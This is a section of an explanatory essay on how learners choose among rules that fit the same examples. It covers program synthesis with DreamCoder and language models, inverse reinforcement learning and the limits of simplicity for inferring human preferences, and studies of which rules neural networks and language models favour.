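### Changing which programs are short

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) keeps the preference for short programs but uses *library learning* to improve the language that determines their length. The system solves a set of practice tasks, looks for parts that the solutions share, and adds useful parts to a library as new words in its language. It also trains a neural network to guess which words a new task will need, then repeats the process with the larger library.

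The system adds a part to its library if doing so reduces this total:

length of the library + sum of the lengths of the solutions rewritten with it

Suppose two practice tasks in the made-up language both require "Dr." before a name. Each solution is 46 bits long, for a total of 92. A new word that writes "Dr." and a space could replace an unused one. Defining it takes four fixed characters and a *Stop*, or 43 bits, and each solution then shrinks to three words, or nine bits. The new total is 43 + 9 + 9 = 61 bits, so the word is worth adding. It would not be worth adding for only one task, because the total would rise from 46 bits to 52.

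The next time a user types "Dr. Rebecca", the intended rule takes nine bits to encode, while the letter-borrowing rule still takes 45. That makes the intended rule 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, times as probable. The wrong rule had been one bit shorter before two earlier tasks reversed the order.

DreamCoder builds new functions from ones it has already learned. From tasks on lists of numbers, it learned a function that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by finding the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls. The equivalent program in the starting language makes 32, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

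Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of 108 text-editing tasks from a 2017 competition within ten minutes. After practising on 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6 per cent. Its search checks programs against the demonstrations, so these figures mainly show how much easier it became to find a program that fits. They are weaker evidence that the program was the one a user would have meant.

Library learning supports the simplicity principle less than it may seem to. The system still prefers short programs and applies the same standard to its language, but it gives a part a short name because past solutions used that part. *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, describes the learned language as in effect a prior over the programs likely to solve tasks in its domain. If the lengths come from a record of past tasks,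 choosing the shortest program largely means choosing what people have usually wanted.

Compressing past solutions into a library adds to that record, because the library can give a short description to a program that nobody has needed before, if the program combines familiar parts. A plain list can't rank a new program. DreamCoder solved more new tasks than versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them. Simplicity therefore helps extend the record to new cases, but it can't correct a record of the wrong tasks. An assistant that has learned from accountants will have a short word for "tax year", so it will be more likely to misfile receipts by tax year when someone is sorting holiday souvenirs.

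### Language models as proposers and judges

Language models have learned from far larger records. A model trained on code assigns a probability to any program, and that probability can serve as a length. A program with a probability of one in a million is about 20 bits long, however many characters it has. Chan and Cotterell prove a version of the guarantee for short rules that uses the model's probability instead of length. As before, if a 20-bit program gives the right answer on 169 random inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on at most one new case in ten.

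Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tested whether language models could replace hand-made programming languages. Models with only general training did poorly, so the researchers took 40 text-editing problems, had a language model write many more programs and inputs like them, and ran the programs to get the outputs. They then trained an open model with 33 billion parameters to infer programs from their inputs and outputs. For each new task, the model proposed many Python programs, and the system discarded those that failed on the demonstrations and picked one of the rest at random.

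The chosen program passed every test case for 82 per cent of tasks, compared with 33 per cent for Flash Fill in Excel. The model wrote at least one correct program for 88 per cent of tasks. So for six per cent of tasks, it had the intended rule among its candidates but chose another that fitted the demonstrations equally well.

A random choice can work here because the model tends to generate programs it assigns high probability. A behaviour that appears often among the proposals is therefore more likely to be chosen. The model still needed tens or hundreds of attempts, and its first was almost never right.

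Li and Ellis also asked which tasks took the most attempts. Neither the length of the program nor its probability before the model saw the demonstrations predicted this well. The best predictor was the program's probability after the model saw them, which suggests that the model used the demonstrations to choose what to propose instead of guessing common programs and checking them. But the model depended on its training tasks much as DreamCoder did. A smaller version scored 76 per cent when trained on problems from the same collection as the test, and 59 per cent when trained on problems from an easier collection.

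Zhang and Park compared language models with older tools at rearranging tables. GPT-4o got 79.7 per cent of table entries right on average in one attempt. Foofah, a tool that searches for a short series of table operations, got 57.1 per cent, and PROSE got 47.3 per cent. Each older tool did well on problems from its own makers and much worse on those from the other tool's makers. The best result, 86.3 per cent, came from trying Foofah first and using GPT-4o where Foofah failed.

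GPT-4o's broader knowledge let it convert names of languages into their standard two-letter codes, which Foofah could not do. But it didn't always apply its knowledge. In a task to extract the years in which authors died, a demonstration turned "6-Nov-62" into 1962, yet GPT-4o's program turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065. A person would reject that answer because the year is in the future. As with the column of numbers that GPT-4o mistook for an index, the program fit the text of the demonstrations but not the meaning of the entries.

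A second model can check for errors like this by looking at the programs' outputs. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), one language model writes several candidate programs, and a more capable one sees a new input with the outputs they produce. The second model reasons about which output is correct, and the system selects the program whose output is closest to its answer. Ellis and Gulwani also used outputs, but with patterns and dictionaries instead of a language model. The method can only help if at least one candidate program gives the right output.

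Chan and Cotterell's system, from November 2026, uses the model's probabilities to choose more inputs and requests the correct output for each. They tested it on 1,114 Python functions with the names hidden, so the models had to rely on the demonstrations. The table shows results for the largest of their six models, Qwen2.5-32B, with up to 30 demonstrations in total.

| Demonstrations at the start | Model chooses inputs and decides when to stop | Chan and Cotterell's method |
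|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% right | 33.4% right |
| 10 | 29.9% right | 41.5% right |

The method helped five of the six models and made the other, Ministral-8B, less accurate. Many failures occurred because the model could not write a program that fitted the examples. Others occurred because overconfidence made the system stop too early, on a wrong program. All six models are small by the standards of 2026, so these scores do not show how well the strongest models would do. The test functions come from programming exercises, some of them from competitions. Chan and Cotterell note that these may not be the programs people would find plausible, and that the models' confidence might match their success more or less closely on programs people do find plausible.

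## Can a preference for simplicity recover what a person wants from what they do?

In programming by example, a demonstration such as "Dr. Rebecca" is by definition exactly what the user wants. Everyday actions are weaker evidence, because people forget things, follow habits and make choices they later regret. A learner that watches someone act has to work out both what the person wants and how well their actions serve it.

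The standard approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ho and colleagues applied to people's paths in the tile experiment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the computer finds behaviour that scores well on it by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The learner can then use that function to plan for situations the person never faced, and may do better than the person. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

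### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. If nothing matters to a person, every action is equally good, so whatever they do counts as optimal.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person behaves optimally and described all the reward functions that would make the observed behaviour optimal. From these, they chose the one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, with a limit on how large rewards can be. This *maximum-margin* method rules out the reward function that is zero everywhere, because its margin is zero. For a customer who always orders tea, the method sets the reward for tea as far above the rewards for other drinks as the limit allows.

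The method has trouble with a customer who orders tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the tenth, because both can be optimal only if they are equally good. *Maximum-entropy* methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, have mostly replaced it. They assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. With σ for the amount of noise:

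P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action / σ)

The value of an action includes the later rewards it leads to. If σ is 1 and the only drinks are tea and coffee, a person who chooses tea nine times in ten values it ln 9, or about 2.2, more than coffee. Entropy measures randomness, and this formula gives the most random behaviour that still earns a given average reward.

Both methods rely on an assumption about rationality rather than a search for the shortest reward function. Even the weaker assumption of noisy rationality can fail, because habits, unlike random slips, don't average out over many observations. If the customer would enjoy coffee more but has avoided it since one bad cup years ago, each further order of tea makes the learner more confident that she prefers tea.

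### What behaviour can settle

The process that turns a reward function into behaviour, whether it is rational or not, is the person's *planner*. Even a learner that knows the planner can't always identify the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under the maximum-entropy model, one can attach any number h to each state of the world and get another reward function that fits equally well:

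new reward = old reward + γ × h(next state) − h(current state)

Here γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step it is delayed. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions.

Suppose a person walks from her desk to the kitchen, makes tea and walks back. One reward function gives her 1 point for making tea. Another also gives her 5 for walking into the kitchen and takes away 5 when she walks out. If we ignore the shrinking of later rewards, every round trip from the desk has the same total under both, so they predict the same behaviour. But suppose an assistant learned the second function with the 5 points attached to the action of pushing through the door. If someone locked the door, the assistant would push at it repeatedly, earning 5 points each time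 and never losing them because it never leaves the kitchen.

Rawat and Rust point out that such rewards agree only as long as actions have the same consequences as before. Researchers can therefore tell them apart by watching the person in two environments that work differently enough, which lets them recover the reward function up to a constant. Alternatively, they can assume that they already know the reward for one action in every state, but if they are wrong, the model will fit the behaviour perfectly and the reward will still be wrong. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a form of simplicity to identify rewards that can vary over time, assuming either that they seldom change or that they combine only a few features.

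A reward function can also fit any noisily rational behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. For the customer who orders tea nine times in ten, tea gets ln 0.9, or about −0.1, and coffee gets ln 0.1, or about −2.3. An assistant with this reward function values the choices she already makes, but has learned nothing about her beyond how often she makes them.

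### Three short explanations of a tea drinker

All of these methods assume a planner. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a learner could instead infer the planner and the reward function together, using a preference for short descriptions to choose among the possible pairs.

They assume the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to observe. An explanation of this behaviour pairs a planner with a reward function, and it fits if applying the planner to the reward function gives exactly that behaviour.

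With no limits on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person for longer or in new environments can't narrow down the reward function, since every pair of planner and reward function that fits already predicts everything she would do.

Regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function, can be large. Whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for learners that see a corrupted version of the reward. One can prove it by comparing a reward function with its negative. The assistant's regrets under the two always add up to the gap between the best and worst possible scores, so at least one regret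 is half the gap or more.

For example, suppose either tea is worth 1 and coffee −1, or the reverse. An assistant that always serves tea has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no other choice has a smaller maximum expected regret. Cautious planning can do better only if the learner can first rule out some of the reward functions.

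A preference for short descriptions might seem to exclude them. But any pair that fits is also a recipe for the behaviour, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three pairs that are hardly any longer than that description. Here is what they look like for the customer who always orders tea:

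| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What an assistant that maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent and follows fixed habits | Order tea, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| She wants to do what she does | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Keep ordering tea |
| She wants the exact opposite and always fails | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Order anything except tea |

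Each pair contains one copy of the behaviour, either in the planner or in the reward function. The rest is short in any ordinary programming language. Writing a zero takes almost no code, and a simple loop finds the action with the highest reward.

The third pair negates both parts of the second, and any explanation can be negated in the same way. If a sensible account of the customer fits, so does one in which she wants the opposite and plans against her own wants. The two accounts are about equally long, so we can't reliably use description length to distinguish what she wants from what she wants to avoid.

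The remaining step is to argue that a sensible account is longer than the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann call an account sensible if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. Such an account has to separate wishes from mistakes in every situation, which takes a lot of detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get the size of the effect right for both.

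Human judgements about rationality also depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to some well-known gambling puzzles, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. The order of questions also affects how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible account needs information that isn't in the behaviour, so it must be longer.

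### How far the argument goes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a suitable language, the three pairs are among the shortest and negation adds little length. They only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer.

Even the proof depends on what counts as a "reasonable" programming language. They acknowledge that one could choose a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol and every other pair is extremely long. They call a language reasonable if it can turn any pair that fits the behavior into one of the three, or into its negation, using at most c extra bits, and they leave the size of c to intuition.

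The size matters because each extra bit halves an account's prior probability. If the sensible account were the shortest and the indifferent one were 20 bits longer, both might count as "among the shortest", but the sensible one would start out about a million times as probable. A NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained that the constant had no upper limit and that the claim about sensible accounts needed more support, but later found the explanation of that claim convincing.

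The proof also leaves open that a sensible account could be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. A list of what a person would do in every situation would be enormous, and "someone who wants these things and plans in this way" might be the best way to compress it. If so, each of the three pairs would contain the sensible account, because each contains the behaviour, and would be slightly longer than it. Evidence that human biases are complicated shows that a sensible account is long, but not that a shorter one exists, because the behaviour it has to produce is complicated too.

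Armstrong and Mindermann's partial answer is that a sensible account specifies both what a person does and how far each action falls short of what she wants. Specifying the shortfall takes extra bits unless there is a simple way to calculate it from her actions, and philosophers and economists have long looked for such a method without success. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. The problem of negation doesn't depend on whether the conjecture is true.

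One could make a similar argument about physics. The history of the universe comes from applying laws to initial conditions, but a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and lists the whole history fits just as well. Physicists can rule out such a law by running an experiment with new initial conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has no such test, because its data already include how the person would behave in every experiment.

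Banning the three pairs on the grounds that nobody is completely indifferent or always wrong would still leave many others that are nearly as short. For example, a pair could divide situations into two kinds by some simple test, and treat the customer as indifferent in one kind and as wanting whatever she does in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use this construction against the suggestion that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners. A penalty for programs that take a long time to run also fails, since the indifferent planner runs about as fast as a program that just produces the behaviour.

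What people say about their wishes also needs interpretation. When the customer says "I should have had the coffee," the remark is itself an action, so a learner that makes no assumptions could treat it as another habit rather than as evidence of the customer's preferences.

None of this matters much if the assistant only has to do as well as the person. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their method performs close to an expert's level, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. An assistant that keeps ordering tea will do as well as the customer. The planner matters when the assistant is supposed to correct her mistakes or act where she can't.

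### What extra assumptions buy

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The learner can't get these from observation alone, but they don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. Different assumptions solve different parts of the problem.

Assuming that a person is noisily rational rules out both the indifferent planner and the planner that always chooses the worst action. This assumption is enough to identify her reward function up to changes such as potential shaping, but it means interpreting her systematic mistakes as preferences.

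One can also tell the learner which mistakes to look for. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Such a model can explain why someone chooses a route home that avoids the bakery, yet regularly buys a doughnut on the way. It can still infer the wrong preferences when people make kinds of mistakes that nobody listed.

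A bias can make behaviour more informative to a learner that knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which she would prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. A learner that knows she is an optimist can tell from her path which reward is larger, but one that assumes she is rational would misunderstand why she went near the hole.

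Other researchers try to learn the biases from data, as the title of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method that starts with a noisily rational planner with many adjustable parts and changes it to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes. The method depends on the person's actual planning being fairly close to noisy rationality, and on supervised training of the planner.

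Knowing either what someone wants or how they make decisions makes it easier to infer the other. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who we can reasonably assume want to win. With that assumption, and some limits on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers could use where players choose to serve to estimate what they believed about their chances. For an assistant, the difficulty is finding tasks where it already knows what a person wants and where the person makes the same kinds of mistakes as in tasks where it doesn't know.

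People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. An assistant with the same assumptions would at least guess much as a person would. But people from different cultures would supply different assumptions, and an assistant that copied those assumptions would also copy the errors people share.

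Finally, we could look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and decides to stay in. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculated Bob's chances from the cards or from his manner. But we would need to know what the program's variables stood for, and the equivalent parts of a brain have no labels.

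### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any practical model of a person leaves something out, so the size of the resulting errors matters. Fit alone is a poor guide to these errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a maximum-entropy model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, but the reward function it gives may not be the person's own.

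In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed mathematically how a wrong model of the person affects the inferred reward function. They count two reward functions as close if optimising one in place of the other would be safe. When the noisily rational model is correct, a learner that uses it infers a reward function that correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. But when the model is even mildly wrong, the error in the reward function can be very large. Their analysis covers both small changes in the observed behaviour and mistakes about details of the planner, such as how heavily the person discounts the future.

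The formula for noisy rationality shows one way small changes can matter. Suppose that, out of a million orders, a customer asks for tea 998,999 times, coffee 1,000 times and water once. With σ set to 1, tea is worth 6.9 more than coffee, and coffee is worth 6.9 more than water. Now suppose the café mishears one order in a thousand as water. Only 0.1 per cent of the orders have changed, but coffee and water now appear to be worth almost the same. This happens because logarithms magnify differences between rare events, and slips and misunderstandings make up most of the data on those events.

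A learner can also misjudge what a person was able to do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The controls are so difficult that the person always spills some. A robot that assumes people can demonstrate anything will conclude that the person wanted to spill the coffee.

A robot can draw opposite conclusions from the same demonstrations and the same two candidate reward functions, depending on what it assumes the person could have done instead. Suppose the person spills 75 per cent of the coffee, and the robot thinks the person wants either to keep the coffee in the cup or to spill it. The reward is the fraction kept or the fraction spilled, and σ is 1/4. If the robot assumes that the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, one demonstration favours "wants to spill"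 by about 7 to 1, and three identical ones favour it by about 400 to 1. If the robot assumes that the only alternative was to spill everything, one demonstration favours "wants to keep it" by about 2.7 to 1, and three favour it by about 20 to 1.

Jonnavittula and Losey compared the effects of overestimating and underestimating what a perfectly rational demonstrator can do. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities becomes certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them may learn nothing but stays uncertain. They therefore recommend underestimating. Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long, because someone trying to do a task well rarely shows how badly it could go. In one of their calculations, a person has at most a 29 per cent chance of showing the worse of two possible results in 50 demonstrations.

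Their robot instead compares each demonstration with similar or simpler ones that the person could probably have produced, for example with a shakier hand, fewer commands or steadier pressure on the joystick. They tested it with ten students, who gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. It estimated the reward more accurately than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and it behaved more as the students wanted. The study is small, and the method needs adjusting for each setting, but it shows that a learner can do better than its demonstrator when it has a reasonable estimate of the demonstrator's limits.

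### Inferring short task descriptions

Simplicity is more useful when a learner fixes the planner in advance and only has to infer the task. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks with *finite automata*, machines that change state as they read a sequence and then accept or reject it. Here the sequence is the colours of the tiles on a path. An automaton's description length depends mainly on the number of transitions between its states.

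In their example, an agent has to cross a grid to a charging point while avoiding lava, and wind sometimes blows it off course. After slipping into water, it detours to a drying tile before continuing. This path satisfies "Reach the charger and avoid lava", but that rule doesn't explain the detour. The right task also requires the agent to dry off between touching water and charging.

The method looks for the automaton with the lowest total of two quantities:

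description length + surprise at the demonstrations

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a noisily rational agent with a given task would produce the demonstrations. Suppose the drying rule adds 4 units of length but raises the probability of the detour from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. Surprise then falls from 4.6 to 0.5, which is just enough to justify the longer rule. A learner that only checked whether the path satisfied each task would have kept the shorter rule.

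There are infinitely many automata, so the method searches for promising ones. It guesses a task, finds a path that the agent could have taken but surprisingly didn't, and provisionally labels that path a failure. In this example, the path is the direct route from the water to the charger. The method then looks for small automata that fit the label, and repeats.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on one incomplete demonstration, with the lava and charging rules already supplied, and on two complete demonstrations without those rules. It learned the drying rule both times. In the first test, it needed fewer than six guesses to find a probable automaton. It clearly outperformed a search that tried automata in order of size. The automata it found still differed from the correct one, mainly in ways that hardly affected behaviour given the grid's layout. More generally, no demonstration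 on a grid without lava could show that the agent must avoid it. The tests were also very small, with only a handful of colours, and their settings favoured automata that don't count.

Other researchers write tasks in *temporal logic*, a language for statements such as "always", "eventually" and "before". *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), by Shah and colleagues, uses Bayes' rule to infer such statements from demonstrations. Its tests include setting a dinner table, for which the researchers knew the correct specification. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) explains that a candidate specification combines conditions that must always hold, things that must eventually happen and rules about their order. The method uses a version of Tenenbaum's size principle in which each extra condition doubles the likelihood of a specification that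 fits.

Someone sets a table three times and always puts down the plate before the bowl. The demonstrations fit the specification "the plate and the bowl must both be on the table", and they also fit a longer one that adds "plate before bowl". Each demonstration doubles the odds in favour of the longer specification, so three independent demonstrations multiply them by eight. The longer specification is then more probable if the prior penalises the extra condition by less than three bits. That result is correct only if the order matters to the person, who may just keep the plates on a nearer shelf.

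A learner can favour tasks that people usually want done instead of those with the shortest descriptions. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a model trained on images and text suggests short programs that might describe a task, and a planner checks how sensible the demonstration would have been for each. In one task, the demonstrator moves an object of a different colour from the rest to the top right corner, but first has to push a green circle out of the way. The planner can identify the circle as an obstacle, so the learner doesn't include moving it in the task. With one to three demonstrations, the system succeeded more often in new scenes than the image-and-text models Zandonati and colleagues compared it with. It allows for clumsy or inefficient movements but still assumes that people act for a reason, so if the demonstrator had moved the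 circle out of habit, the system would tend to favour a task that made the move useful.

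## Which rule do neural networks and language models pick?

A robot that searches through automata can measure the length of every candidate task, because its designers chose the language its rules are written in. Neural networks turn inputs into outputs using up to billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and nobody specifies which rules they will consider. Researchers can still find out which rules a network favours by using the design Abriola and colleagues used on people. They give the network examples that fit two known rules, then test it on a case where the rules disagree.

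Language models learn rules in two ways. During training, their weights are adjusted to fit an enormous amount of text. After training, with their weights fixed, they can work out a rule from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

### A prompt that fits two rules

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested in-context learning in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule copies the first bit. The complex rule takes the majority of three others, for example the second, fourth and fifth:

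| Input | First bit | Majority of second, fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10111 | 1 | 1 |
| 01000 | 0 | 0 |
| 11010 | 1 | 1 |
| 01010 (new case) | 0 | 1 |

When every example fitted both the first-bit rule and the majority rule, GPT-4's answers to the new case matched the first-bit rule. Its answers agreed more with the majority rule when the examples contradicted the first-bit rule.

The second result is weaker than it looks because Deora and colleagues filled its prompts only with examples on which the two rules gave different answers. Every label was therefore the opposite of the first bit, so the rule "write the opposite of the first bit" fitted all the examples. That rule also gives the same answer as the majority rule on the new case, so GPT-4 may simply have switched from one short rule to another.

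Deora and colleagues found better evidence by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models. In one task, each prompt listed sets of ten numbers, with a weighted sum for each set. Half of the training prompts used multipliers for all ten numbers, and the other half used them for only the first five. Seven examples of a five-multiplier rule are enough to work out those five exactly, but infinitely many sets of ten multipliers also fit the examples. Given such examples, the network's predictions were much closer to the five-multiplier answer than to a standard ten-multiplier one. The network used all ten multipliers when the examples required them. A Bayesian learner would do the same, because the Occam factor penalises the five extra multipliers.

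Another task used sequences in which the next symbol depended on either the last symbol or the last three. With an alphabet of three symbols, the short memory has 6 free probabilities and the long memory has 54. In a long sequence, a Bayesian learner in effect penalizes each free probability by about half the natural logarithm of the sequence's length. Over 300 symbols, that is about 2.9 for each of the long memory's 48 extra probabilities, so the long memory must improve the log-likelihood by about 137 to make up the difference. The networks used the short memory unless the sequence required the long one.

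Deora and colleagues' networks chose the simplest sufficient rule only among the kinds of rules they were trained on. Those trained only on the long memory kept using it on sequences where the last symbol was enough. A network trained on memories of one and three symbols did not settle clearly on either when tested on sequences with a memory of two.

### When the model has to find the rule

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to write down their hypotheses. Each puzzle describes an imaginary world as a tree of categories, with invented names such as "wumpus" so that models cannot rely on facts learned in training. The researchers hid some statements about this world, listed observations those statements would explain, and asked the model to supply the missing statements.

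In an illustration with real animals, the hidden statements are "Fae is a tiger", "all mammals are hairy" and "all rodents are mammals". A model could keep the first two, replace the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and add "all cats are hairy". These five statements also explain all the observations, but they appear in the explanations an average of twice each, while the hidden statements appear three times each. Sun and Saparov therefore give the longer answer a score of 2/3.

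All the models were right more than 80 per cent of the time with one hidden statement and the shallowest tree. With several hidden statements, nearly every model's accuracy fell from above 80 per cent to below 50 when the tree grew from one level to two. On four-level trees, each model explained all the observations in at least a fifth of the puzzles, but hardly ever with the simplest set of statements. GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, did better than an older open model but still explained the observations far more often than they found the simplest explanation. Common mistakes included reversing a statement ("all mammals are cats") and repeating an observation as a hypothesis.

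These results are compatible with those of Deora and colleagues. GPT-4 had to predict one bit, and the simple rule was very easy to notice, whereas Sun and Saparov's models had to search for a small set of statements that worked together. A learner can prefer the simplest rule it has found and still miss a simpler one. The two studies also measure simplicity differently. "All rodents are mammals" is no shorter than "all rats are mammals" but explains more, so a preference for short statements alone would not favor it.

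### What wrong answers reveal

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that would produce wrong answers given to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the coloured-grid puzzles that Ahn and colleagues gave to people. For each wrong grid, a language model proposed edits to a program for the intended rule, and the researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced the grid exactly. They found at least one such program for 51 to 63 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the model.

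These programs tended to be short, even compared with programs that the same procedure produced for correct answers. The models were the open models Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the second was run at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Correct answers | How much shorter the programs for wrong answers were |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% |
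| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% |

More reasoning was therefore associated with less simplification. But only 3.0 per cent of the reconstructed rules for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 6.7 per cent of those for Qwen3.5-27B fitted every demonstration. A further 20 and 40 per cent, respectively, fitted some. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two demonstrations but fails on the third. LeGris and colleagues compare both people and models to someone who settles for a rule that is good enough. This is a different fault from choosing badly among rules that fit every demonstration.

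The method could not have found an overcomplicated rule. Edits could replace or remove lines of the intended program but never make it longer.

### Right answers for unintended reasons

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* examined the rules themselves. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that each centre on one of 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The researchers asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They compared the models' responses with people's answers from an earlier study.

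Members of the team sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule captured the idea behind the puzzle, an *unintended* rule fitted every demonstration without capturing that idea, and an *incorrect* rule failed on the demonstrations. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed 85 per cent of the time. The table shows the rules behind correct grids when the models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code.

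| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 73% |
| Of these, intended rule | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Unintended rule | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect rule | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Unclear or missing rule | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

About 27 per cent of correct answers from o3 and Gemini rested on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people.

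The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify almost a fifth of people's rules. It rises to 9 per cent if those rules are left out, and would be 26 per cent, close to the figure for o3, if they were all unintended or incorrect. The earlier study also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong. People saw coloured pictures, while the models were given arrays in which each colour was a number from 0 to 9. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw the numbers.

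Some of the unintended rules were much more complicated than the intended ones. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to extract one copy of a repeating pattern. o3 wrote a five-step procedure that closed up the gaps in each row, found the shortest repeating unit of every row, and then searched for a repeating block of rows. The researchers suggest that models turn to such rules after simpler attempts have failed.

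The choice of rule language explains part of this. Someone looking at a picture sees objects at once and has no reason to think that red is greater than blue, but for a learner that reads colours as numbers, "the largest colour" is a very short rule. In one puzzle about position, o3 used the largest colour number to pick out the cells that mattered, because that happened to work in both demonstrations.

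To test how much models depend on the numbers, the researchers replaced those in the original corpus with symbols such as "?" and "&". The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 77 and 81 per cent in two runs to 63 and 67 per cent. The drop suggests that the model had adapted to the usual numbers, but it doesn't show which rules the model used.

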